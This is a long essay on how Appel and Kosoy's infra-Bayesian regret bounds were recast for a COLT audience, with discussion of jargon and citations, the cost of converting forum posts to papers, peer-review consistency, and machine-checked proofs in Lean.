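Appel and Kosoy announced their 2025 result on LessWrong as infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) presents the same result to COLT's readers without using the word "infra-Bayesian" or mentioning alignment in its main text. Translating work this way replaces an agenda's own definitions, benchmarks and references with those of an established field. This takes time, and some of the original reasons for the work get lost. It also puts the authors in contact with people who have studied the same problem under another name.

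### The vocabulary

| On the forums | In the COLT paper | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | Robust | Allowing for parts of the world that no single probability distribution describes |
| Hypothesis | Multivalued model | A rule that gives, for each action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen |
| Infra-Bayesian belief | Imprecise belief | A convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member |
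| Infra-MDP | Robust Markov decision process | An environment that moves from state to state, with odds that the model only partly fixes |
| Garrabrant induction | Prediction-market estimator | A forecaster that works like a betting market |

Garrabrant induction is named after Scott Garrabrant, who devised it with colleagues at MIRI to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

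Most of these swaps lose nothing, because the original and standard terms refer to the same objects. The exception is the infra-Bayesian belief. The general theory on the forums uses infradistributions, of which plain convex sets are the simplest kind, and the COLT paper covers only that kind.

Kosoy had already translated the theory into other standard terms in her 2024 master's thesis. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* uses the vocabulary of imprecise probability, where a convex set of distributions is a "credal set", while the COLT paper takes the word "robust" from a branch of reinforcement learning. The standard word in the thesis title was also more accurate than "infra-Bayesian". Kosoy explains in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* that she left "infra-Bayesian" out of the title because the thesis's guarantee holds for the worst hypothesis in the class, so nothing about it is Bayesian in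 any interesting sense.

### Worst-case reward and maximin regret

In the COLT paper's framework, an agent chooses an action in each round, sees an outcome, and calculates its reward, a number between 0 and 1, using a rule it knows in advance. A model lists the distributions that nature may use for each action. Nature can switch between them each round and can react to the agent's past actions.

Suppose there are two arms. One pays 1 with a probability that may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5. The worst-case expected reward of an action is the lowest average that the model allows, so it is 0.4 for the uncertain arm and 0.5 for the steady one. The maximin reward, which is the benchmark for infra-Bayesian regret, is the highest of these worst cases, 0.5. Regret over T rounds is then

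T × (maximin reward) − (expected total reward),

calculated for the least favourable behaviour that the model permits. An agent that always chooses the steady arm has zero regret. An agent that always chooses the uncertain arm can have a regret of up to 0.1 per round, because nature may hold that arm at 0.4.

The cautious agent's regret is zero even if the uncertain arm pays 0.9 all year. The benchmark is stronger than this suggests, because the agent needs low regret on every true model in its class, and several can be true at once. Suppose the class also includes a model in which the uncertain arm pays at least 0.6. If the arm really pays 0.7, both models are true, and low regret on the second requires an average of about 0.6 per round. The agent can't reach that with the steady arm, so it has to learn to use the uncertain one. Appel and Kosoy note that any agent with low regret on the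 whole class will exploit a friendly environment in this way, up to the most optimistic guarantee that holds.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The paper extends a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues, who introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021. The coefficient measures how hard a decision problem is to learn. For ordinary models, which give one distribution per action, it determines the best achievable regret almost exactly.

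A player at a two-armed machine estimates that the left arm pays a dollar 60% of the time and the right arm 50%. A rival model puts the left arm at 60% and the right arm at 70%. Both models predict the same results for the left arm, so a player who only pulls left can never learn which is correct. If the rival model is correct, that player loses an average of ten cents a round, forever, compared with pulling right. Enough pulls on the right arm would show which model is correct, but each one loses an average of ten cents if the original estimate was right.

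Foster and colleagues make this trade-off precise with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. A model is a near-mimic of the estimate if the average squared distance between them, weighted by how often the player takes each action, is at most ε², where ε is a small threshold. The player picks the mix of actions that minimizes the largest regret among near-mimics, and that minimum is the coefficient. With just the two models above and ε² at 0.001, pulling the right arm on slightly under 5% of rounds is enough to stop the rival from being a near-mimic. This costs about half a cent per round if the estimate is right, and the player soon finds out if it's wrong.

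Appel and Kosoy had to change the definition in three places to make it work for sets of distributions. One change is to how it measures distance. If the estimate puts an arm's payout at 50% and a model allows anything from 40% to 90%, the model could have produced everything the estimate predicts, so it should count as a perfect mimic. The estimate could not have produced everything the model allows, so they measure in one direction only, from the distribution in the estimate that lies farthest from the model's set to the nearest member of that set.

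The regret term also changes. A multivalued model gives only a worst case for each action, and the actual outcome is often better. The new term therefore compares the model's maximin reward with the reward the current estimate predicts the player will earn, and relies on the forecaster to keep that estimate close to reality.

Appel and Kosoy also soften the threshold. Foster and colleagues' 2023 algorithm didn't carry over to sets, mainly because it gave no guarantee about models outside the near-mimics. In the new version, the calculation still includes half the regret of a model at twice the permitted squared distance. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Their main theorem limits regret over T rounds to 2T times this coefficient, plus a term for forecasts that were too optimistic and a small term for the chance that the forecaster fails.

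### The forecaster

An accurate forecaster can't be too optimistic for long with ordinary models, but it can with sets. Suppose a true model says an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction agrees with the model, since 0.9 is at least 0.7, but a player who relies on it will get less than predicted every round. Predicting the average of past outcomes doesn't reliably solve this.

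The solution is an imaginary betting market. Each model in the class has a bettor with some wealth, who bets against the market whenever the market's forecast falls outside what the model allows. An extra bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than the market expects. In each round, the algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, that model's bettor would keep profiting until it owned more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. The total error is therefore limited. If there are 1,000 models and the player accepts a 1% chance of failure, the squared errors add up to no more than about 12, however long play continues. The pessimist limits over-optimism in the same way, to an amount that grows with the square root of T.

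On LessWrong, Appel and Kosoy presented this market as the remarkable part. Infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction both grew out of attempts to understand uncertainty about the results of computations, and now one algorithm used both. They said this made them more confident that they were on the right path. The COLT paper mentions the connection only in half a sentence, which credits the idea of imitating a market to three earlier works. These include Garrabrant's paper with his colleagues and a 2005 paper on defensive forecasting by Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura.

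### What a theorist gains from the result

A learning theorist can tell whether a regret bound improves on the last one without caring about either theory. Appel and Kosoy apply their theorem to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, and prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound, from Yi Tian and colleagues in 2021, was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

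With ten states, ten actions, ten steps per episode (H = 10) and 100 million episodes, the old and new bounds are equal on a common reward scale, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formulas give 10⁸ for the old bound and 10⁷ for the new one only because they scale rewards differently. Tian and colleagues let the total reward in an episode go as high as H, while Appel and Kosoy in effect cap it at 1. Appel and Kosoy say this difference accounts for one of the two factors of H in the older formula.

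| Episodes | New bound | Earlier bound on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10⁷ (0.1 per episode) | 10⁷ (0.1 per episode) |
| 10 billion | 10⁸ (0.01) | 2.2 × 10⁸ (0.022) |
| 100 trillion | 10¹⁰ (0.0001) | 10¹¹ (0.001) |

The new bound is better than the earlier one only once T exceeds S⁷A. That threshold can be too high to reach in practice, since no robot will attempt a task 100 trillion times, but theorists care about the exponent of T. The earlier bound grows as T to the power of two-thirds and the new one as the square root of T, which is the usual rate for well-behaved learning problems. The result shows that letting nature choose from a set of distributions doesn't have to worsen the exponent.

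The paper also improves on Kosoy's own thesis. Her bound for linear bandits grew with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space, while the new one grows linearly with the dimension, as in the classical theory. The JMLR version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a ten-dimensional example in which a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month while one symptom comes and goes unpredictably. In that example, the bound's dimension factor would fall from 100 to 10.

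One of two large gaps is between the general upper and lower bounds. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks with the square root of ε, the paper's upper bound on regret grows as T to the three-quarters, setting aside forecasting errors, while the lower bound grows as the square root of T. After 100 million rounds, those rates give a million and ten thousand. The bounds are still enough to determine whether any algorithm can keep regret below a power of T with an exponent below 1, provided that a good enough forecaster exists. Foster and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary models is considerably tighter.

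The other gap is that the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, could achieve regret proportional to √T. This may be the most useful passage in the paper for recruitment, because it gives a COLT reader a precise problem with a known target that they can work on without knowing infra-Bayesianism.

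### What the translation left out

The paper opens with three possible applications. A household robot can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but can't put a single probability distribution on what people will do. A self-driving car has the same trouble with the habits of individual drivers and whatever is about to come into range of its sensors. An AI system managing an investment portfolio faces traders who study its past behaviour to profit from it.

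An alignment researcher would recognise all of these as cases where realizability fails. But the framework takes the reward rule as given, so the agent in each case knows exactly what its reward is, and alignment researchers worry a great deal about how to give an AI system the right goals. Kosoy's agenda treats regret bounds as one step towards a theory that could deal with this problem, but the paper doesn't mention the later steps.

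None of its 27 references is a forum post. A reader who was already curious could find hints in the acknowledgements, which thank MIRI and three other funders, and in Appel's affiliation with the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), an alignment organisation. The main text of Kosoy's JMLR paper doesn't mention alignment either, so a theorist could read both papers without learning that there is an agenda to join.

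Appel and Kosoy keep Kosoy's case against realizability, but restate it in terms that a reinforcement-learning theorist can accept at once. They say that a class of models that included an exact description of physics would be too large to use.

The COLT paper develops only the regret bounds and leaves out the stranger arguments for infra-Bayesianism. When Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, asked what the original posts had contributed, Kosoy listed a rule for updating beliefs, the combination of that rule with regret bounds and Markov decision processes, and an application to Newcomb-type problems, in which somebody predicts an agent's decision and arranges the world accordingly before the agent acts. Kosoy said that realizability always fails in these problems, and that the same difficulty affects agents that modify themselves or build agents smarter than themselves.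 Self-modifying agents may be the best reason for someone worried about advanced AI to care about infra-Bayesianism, but a reviewer assessing a regret bound has little use for them.

Kosoy made a similar cut in the thesis. In her forum note, she mentions the natural open question of whether the results extend to more general infradistributions. She left it out of the thesis because it "requires too much additional context to motivate". She needed only one sentence for it on the forum, where readers had the context or could follow a link to it. An author who spent four of a COLT submission's 12 main pages on infradistributions would have to drop some of the results.

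Readers had trouble with the forum version too. Filan told Kosoy that many people seemed to be putting off the infra-Bayesian posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit of reading them was unclear. A reader of the 2025 announcement who asked for a gentler explanation was referred to Appel and Kosoy's paper, which assumes no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism or Garrabrant induction. It explains all its results in the first 13 of its 83 pages in the proceedings, and the remaining 70 or so are mostly proofs. The paper was written for outsiders, but it also became the introduction for forum readers. Another reader tried to restate the algorithm as a story about a trading firm, and learned that the story was roughly on the right track but wrong in several places.

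### What the older literature gave back

Kosoy admitted to Filan in 2022 that the updating rule in the original posts wasn't entirely new. The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent one. They described it in terms of preferences between policies, whereas the posts used convex sets of objects called a-measures, so the two accounts look nothing alike. She still claimed credit for the mathematical language and for the link to reinforcement learning. This is a smaller claim than a new theory of belief, and a theorist who knows the economics literature is more likely to accept it. Kosoy evidently knew about the overlap about three years before the COLT paper, so no COLT referee had to find it. She needed to look for her own idea under other people's names for it, as does anyone preparing a paper for a field with a long history.

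Tian and colleagues are a closer match. They produced an infra-Bayesian result without knowing it, while studying games between two players who want opposite things, with no interest in imprecise beliefs. A robust Markov decision process is mathematically the same as such a game, with nature as the opponent. Kosoy says in her forum note that their bound technically counts as a robust regret bound.

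Their paper also defends the agenda's most questionable choice, which is to measure regret relative to a guarantee. The usual standard in adversarial settings is the best action in hindsight, and a sceptical theorist will ask why the agenda doesn't use it. Tian and colleagues proved that in some robust environments, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Maximin regret avoids this impossibility. The argument is more convincing because it comes from theorists with no stake in infra-Bayesianism.

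Writing for COLT also meant explaining why existing ways of relaxing realizability aren't good enough. Some theorists accept a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest model. This typically requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, but real approximations tend to fail outside the region they were made for. Others let the environment change adversarially between episodes, but learning is then provably intractable. Most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes that the agent trains in a good simulator and that reality differs from it by at most a fixed amount. Appel and Kosoy instead want an agent that learns directly from a world nobody can simulate well.

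The borrowed vocabulary can also mislead readers. A COLT reader who sees "robust" in the title may well expect a paper about simulators, and part of the introduction then has to correct that expectation. A coined word like "infradistribution" can't mislead someone who has never seen it. The borrowed word is still the better choice for a title, because it gets even the reader who expected simulators to open the paper.

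Academic supervision seems to have helped too. In the JMLR paper, Kosoy thanks her thesis adviser for "emphasizing the need for examples", and the examples are good. One simplifies the traffic-light problem to a town with three roads. The first runs from the houses to the beach, the second runs from the houses to the cinema, and the third crosses both. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. A conventional model would need to predict that choice. Kosoy's model has two unknown numbers, the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road, and leaves the rest unspecified. The algorithm can learn the two numbers and set the lights to keep waiting times down under the worst split between beach and cinema. This example makes it easier for a newcomer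 to see what a partial hypothesis is for than Kosoy's earlier example about odd and even bits.

### Jargon and citations

Several correlational studies bear on whether plain words bring readers. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that attracts biologists, geologists and others who don't always agree on terms. Papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, did a similar analysis of philosophy papers, using a different measure of jargon. More jargon went with about 0.6 fewer citations after five years and 0.9 fewer after ten. The difference is considerable, since the average ten-year-old paper in the sample had about 6.5 citations.

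Noichl points out that jargon may just be a sign of specialisation. A paper on a very narrow question uses technical words and has few possible readers, and it would have few even in plain English. If that explains most of the pattern, changing "infra-Bayesian" to "robust" would not by itself bring in more readers.

The most relevant evidence for an alignment agenda is about how jargon affects a paper's reach in other fields. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, measured jargon in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They gave a word a high score if it was common in one subfield and rare elsewhere. They also used a language model to separate the meanings of ordinary words like "bias", which statisticians and electrical engineers use differently. The link between jargon and total citations varied by field and was sometimes positive, but jargon was almost always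 associated with less influence on other disciplines.

That fits a founder who writes for two groups. On the Alignment Forum, "infradistribution" saves time and shows regular readers that a post belongs to a series they know. It does neither for a learning theorist, the kind of reader the founder has too few of. The second kind of jargon that Lucy and colleagues measured, familiar words used in a specialized sense, is harder for authors to notice in their own writing. Kosoy's forum note refers to "infra-Bayesian laws", and an outsider will know the word "law" but not what it means there.

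Common terms also make a paper easier to find. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a 2024 guide for authors, recommends using the terms that appear most often in related papers and putting the important ones near the start of the abstract, since some search engines don't show all of it. A theorist might search for "regret bounds", "robust" or "online decision making", but only someone who had already heard of "infra-Bayesian" would search for it.

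*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared abstracts across several disciplines and found that following half of the usual writing tips, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. A longer abstract may do better because it contains more of the words that people search for. The COLT abstract uses terms that most LessWrong readers wouldn't understand, such as "decision-estimation coefficients" and "power-law learnability", but they are its audience's own jargon. The studies give more reason to adopt another field's technical terms than to avoid technical terms altogether.

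### Counting the hours

Few people have recorded how long it takes to turn a forum post into a paper. Issa Rice and David Manheim did so for an article about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents. Rice guessed that the original post had taken less than 20 hours to write, because most of the reading and thinking had been done for an earlier project. Converting it into a paper took 89 logged hours, plus somewhere between 20 and 60 from Manheim, who put the total at about 150.

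Manheim thought that much of the conversion time was well spent, because writing more, making figures and adding citations improved the substance. Adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with page margins and diagram code did not. Formatting is also cheap to outsource. Neel Nanda was paying someone about $200 to typeset one long post, and an AI system can now do most of that job in minutes. Manheim had another project, a series of posts that had taken at least a thousand hours, edited into a single report for a couple of thousand dollars, probably a few dozen hours of work. That report kept its screenshots and was never properly typeset. The amount of work seems to depend less on the length of the original than on how much new writing the authors choose to add.

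By a rough, illustrative calculation, a small increase in the chance of recruiting a theorist would justify spending 150 hours on the conversion. That is about 8% of a full-time researcher's year of roughly 1,800 hours. The conversion recovers that time on average if it raises the chance of gaining one person-year of work from a new theorist by about 8 percentage points, compared with leaving the result on the forum. If the founder has to spend 200 hours teaching the recruit, the required increase is a little over 9 points. The recruit's ability matters more. If a year of the recruit's time is also worth only half a year of the founder's, the required increase is about 21 points.

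These hours are for a conceptual article with no theorems. A COLT paper needs new theorems with complete proofs, and nobody seems to have logged how long those take. If the authors spent another 1,000 hours proving them only to get into the conference, the break-even chance would be about 64%, and very few papers could offer a chance that high.

Appel and Kosoy probably would have wanted most of their theorems even without a conference. In her forum note, Kosoy describes the bandit bound as a test, in a simple setting, of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs impossible amounts of data. If the bounds had been hopeless, she would have needed to know that for the agenda. The work they did specifically for COLT was closer to what Rice and Manheim logged, such as finding the right comparisons and working out how the new results relate to earlier ones.

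Appel and Kosoy also depended on other people's progress. The first infra-Bayesian posts date from 2020, but Foster and colleagues didn't introduce the decision-estimation coefficient until the end of 2021. Before then, there was no general theory of this kind to extend, and a paper on infra-Bayesian regret would have had to build much more of its own machinery for reviewers who had no reason to want it. A founder can't replace this outside progress by working longer hours. An agenda that consists mainly of definitions is even harder to translate, because its founder would first have to find and prove the theorems.

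## What peer review and forum moderation tell a theorist

If a learning theorist sees that COLT has accepted a paper on infra-Bayesianism, or that the Journal of Symbolic Logic has printed a theorem by someone at MIRI, they might conclude that the proofs are right, that the result is new, or that the problem is worth caring about. Referees should consider all three, but acceptance is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

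### Whether the proofs are right

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, posted a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2016, and the Journal of Symbolic Logic published it in 2019. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Critch's version limits the length of the proofs, so it covers real programs with finite time. It implies that two programs will cooperate even if each does so only after proving that the other will, as long as they can read each other's code and search through long enough proofs.

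Most people expect each program to wait for the other until both give up. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Readers therefore can't judge by intuition whether the theorem is true and have to rely on the proof.

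The published proof had a gap, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes how it was found. One AI model had written about 200 pages of open problems overnight, and Lionel Levine asked another, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that they were well posed and still open. While checking a problem about proof lengths, Sol found the gap and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July 2026.

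Critch's preprint required the limit on proof length to grow fast enough. Levine's list of open problems now includes establishing, for a specific proof system, the "internal domination" that the theorem needs. This seems to mean that the system itself must be able to prove that the limit grows fast enough. A careful referee can easily miss this kind of condition.

Public criticism had missed it too. Five months after the preprint appeared, Patrick Stevens (2016) objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the length at which cooperation begins might be a "non-standard" number. Such numbers are larger than every ordinary whole number, so no real program could search that far, but the usual axioms of arithmetic can't rule them out. Stevens acknowledged that the theorem and its proof might both be correct.

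Levine reports that a version of the theorem has since been proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Levine credits that version, which uses a purpose-built proof system, to the workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*. In November, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a version for a concrete extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Their threshold is an ordinary number, so Stevens's worry doesn't arise in their system.

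Critch had assumed that the system could confirm a proof in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proof that the number grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length. This weaker bound is enough because the argument confirms only proofs that are tiny compared with the search limit. Proving it took about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the code.

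The theorem therefore still held, with a corrected hypothesis. An unrefereed preprint that Critch wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell in 2022 had a worse error, a false example about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". According to the preprint, this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, given enough room to search for a proof, it defects against every opponent. If it finds the proof, it defects, and then "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true simply because it doesn't cooperate. Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into an actual proof.

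Two examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and the first is known only because somebody happened to look. But they fit mathematicians' usual assumption that a published theorem is probably true in substance, though not always in every stated condition. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune article reposted by QOSHE, describes a similar case involving Robert Aumann's famous 1976 theorem. A formal verification system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. When the Harvard economist Scott Kominers called colleagues about it, they said that it made sense and that Aumann knew.

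Specialists often know such repairs, but a newcomer has only the printed version. People can also drop conditions when they restate a theorem. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* shows that a widely cited theorem about actor-critic learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is false as commonly stated. That version omits the assumption that certain quantities stay bounded, without which the learning process can diverge. A theorist who wants to build on an alignment result should therefore reread its hypotheses, even if it appeared in a good journal.

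### Whether the result is new

Referees can recognise only the precedents they know. COLT's acceptance of Appel and Kosoy's paper is good evidence that their regret bound was new to learning theory, because COLT's reviewers know that literature and the paper compares its bound directly with Tian and colleagues' bound. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the underlying ideas were new to economics, since a bandit specialist might easily not know Gilboa and Schmeidler's earlier version of Kosoy's updating rule.

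Proof checkers don't detect whether an argument has been published before. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that an AI-generated proof about sphere packing reuses an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller without citing it. A Cambridge mathematician has raised a similar complaint about an AI result in group theory. The researchers who wrote up these results had verified the arguments in Lean, and the critics found the overlap by reading.

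AI may be able to help check novelty, since Levine's audit also covered whether each problem was still open. For now, a theorist can treat a paper's acceptance as evidence that the work is new to the venue's field. A forum post provides weaker evidence, because its readers mostly know other forum posts.

### How much depends on the referees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2021 the organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two randomly formed committees, each with one area chair and the usual number of reviewers. Neither committee knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of a smaller experiment in 2014.

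| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. So a second committee would accept about half of the papers that the first had accepted, and about 15% of those that had been rejected by the first or withdrawn. A paper's acceptance is therefore useful but limited evidence that other reviewers would approve of it.

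Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If a weak acceptance and a near miss count as agreement, the disagreement rate drops to 16%. But in 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees also rarely agreed on which papers to recommend for the conference's special presentations. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

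Newer estimates are similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to estimate how often a second committee would have disagreed with the first at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and got 20–25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend over time. The real disagreement may be higher, because the method somewhat overstated agreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) finds that, in data from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

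*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI models agree with each other more than human committees do. But part of that comparison involved running the same model twice, and a model that misjudges a new framework once will probably misjudge it again. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI in peer review that ICML, another large conference, ran in 2026.

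Nobody seems to have run such an experiment at COLT. Its reviewers may agree more often, since they can check whether a proof is correct. They still have to decide whether a correct theorem is interesting enough, and most of their disagreement may well be about that.

### Whether the problem matters

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later checked whether reviewers had recognised important work. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found no correlation between the quality scores of accepted papers and their later citations, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

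In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, assessed importance more directly. It had outside academics and its own technical advisers review recent MIRI papers, and it published the academics' reviews anonymously. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it could fund. It held the second view tentatively, and some of its advisers were more hopeful. It compared the output under review to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, but still gave MIRI $500,000.

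The following year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers rated highly had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction. Forum users call this method Garrabrant induction. Critch's theorem, also MIRI work, appeared in the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019. Appel and Kosoy later drew on the logical induction paper for their COLT result. MIRI has moved most of its effort to policy and public communication.

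The reviewers in 2016 weren't obviously wrong, since later uses of one idea don't show that the whole agenda reduces risk. But they were judging relevance to AI risk, which journals and conferences rarely ask reviewers to assess. COLT's reviewers couldn't have judged whether Appel and Kosoy's paper helps with alignment, a subject its main text never mentions. A theorist who wants to know has to ask alignment researchers, who disagree among themselves.

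### What arXiv and LessWrong turn away

arXiv's moderators apply a looser test, and forum users who have dealt with them describe very different experiences. One had posted 28 papers without a single delay and usually needed less than 15 minutes for each. Another had got a paper through that he later called poorly researched and wished he hadn't posted. Meanwhile, moderators refused a long introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, whose author suspected the casual tone, the funny pictures or the single-column layout. Several commenters blamed formatting for the rejection of Neel Nanda's analysis, whose content one arXiv moderator had apparently liked.

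Moderation also varies by subject. The General Mathematics category attracts the most junk, so moderators watch it most closely, and a paper listed in several categories has to satisfy the moderators of each. A paper's presence on arXiv is therefore weak evidence that it is good, and its absence is even weaker evidence that it is bad.

LessWrong now also rejects work that a language model has generated, co-written or edited. In 2026 it automatically rejected a mathematician's guide to AI safety for other mathematicians under this rule. The guide answered common doubts, such as whether the field is just ugly linear algebra, and listed fellowships, funders and ways to start a reading group. It ended by acknowledging help from two AI models.

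The rule is understandable, because a forum's volunteers can't read everything a model can write. Here it blocked a mathematician trying to recruit other mathematicians through the route that is supposed to have the fewest gatekeepers. Levine's survey has the same purpose and relied more on AI, since a Claude model drafted each section before Levine edited it extensively. It is on arXiv, and Levine thanks an anonymous referee for comments. The guide is still on its author's website, but LessWrong readers are less likely to come across it there.

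A theorist who reads a post on LessWrong can therefore be fairly confident that a person wrote it, if authors are honest about their methods. That is useful when text is easy to generate, but it doesn't show whether the mathematics is right.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Machine checking does much of the work that readers used to trust referees to do. A human referee could not realistically check the 159,000 lines that Duclaux and colleagues produced, but a reader who trusts Lean and its logic library needs to inspect only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. This holds even though AI agents wrote most of the proofs.

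The checker itself can have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 would accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the flaw. A more common problem is that a correct proof can establish a different statement from the one its author intended. In the Lean community's chat, Jason Rute (2025) recommends settling the formal statement in advance, so that whoever finds the proof can't change it unnoticed.

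Alignment researchers have already run into this on LessWrong. One posted an AI-generated Lean proof about natural latents, a theory of when two agents' internal concepts must be translatable into each other, and declined to give the argument in prose because it was too ugly. A commenter pointed out that AI systems sometimes prove something other than the intended claim. Before the post appeared, the commenter had independently written the same conjecture in Lean without AI. With a little extra code, the new proof worked for that version too, which is more checking than most journal referees would have done.

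Once correct proofs are easy to produce, a new theorem is weaker evidence of its author's ability. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to problems that experts and students may have avoided because they were thought to be hard. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes seeing AI solve a problem that he had left open in 2016. He presumed that the proof was correct, having heard that there was a Lean version, and went on to discuss the problem's value. He wrote that it was nowhere near the most important problem in quantum information, but that it had taught him a lot of mathematics.

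In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what their profession should reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that hiring and promotion have relied mainly on theorems for decades. The participants want mathematicians to stop valuing the first proof of a result most, particularly where AI can produce it with little work. They would give more credit for new questions and conjectures, for opening research directions, and for turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. They want formal proof to supplement existing practice, and they say authors remain responsible for their claims even when a checker has confirmed them.

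Alignment agendas could benefit if departments follow this advice. Founders like Kosoy spend much of their time on definitions and questions, which have earned little credit without theorems. A student who explained infra-Bayesianism clearly to learning theorists would also have work to show a hiring committee. But these are recommendations from a two-day meeting, and for now a student still needs papers.

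### What a referee adds

A proof checker will accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute mentions this as one of the simple ways a Lean proof can look better than it is. A good referee asks whether the assumptions ever hold, and whether they hold in the cases the author cares about.

Lean would also certify a regret bound against any benchmark, including one so low that every agent meets it. COLT's reviewers had to decide whether a guaranteed reward is a sensible standard for an agent, and whether Appel and Kosoy's better exponent was a real advance, given that it helps only after an enormous number of episodes. Another committee might have decided differently, but Appel and Kosoy did have to persuade several specialists they hadn't chosen.

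For a student who is thinking of spending a year on infra-Bayesianism, a Lean proof would give assurance that the existing theorems are sound. COLT accepted one of Kosoy's papers in 2025 and another in 2026, which suggests that reviewers there regard such work as part of their subject and that the student's own paper would get a hearing.

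## Which alignment results theorists cite, teach and build on

The case for academic publication assumes that theorists will cite work published at COLT or in JMLR, and that some will improve on it. Most citation chains in alignment theory are still short, and many end with work by people who already cared about alignment.

### The follow-up to Kosoy's papers

The publication database csauthors lists eight papers by Kosoy between 2019 and 2026. It shows no chain of joint papers linking her to Paul Erdős, a mathematician who had hundreds of co-authors, though most established mathematicians have such a chain. A single paper with Shay Moran, whose group she belongs to at the Technion, would almost certainly create one. The lack of a chain reflects collaboration rather than citation, but it suggests that publishing hasn't yet brought her a mainstream co-author.

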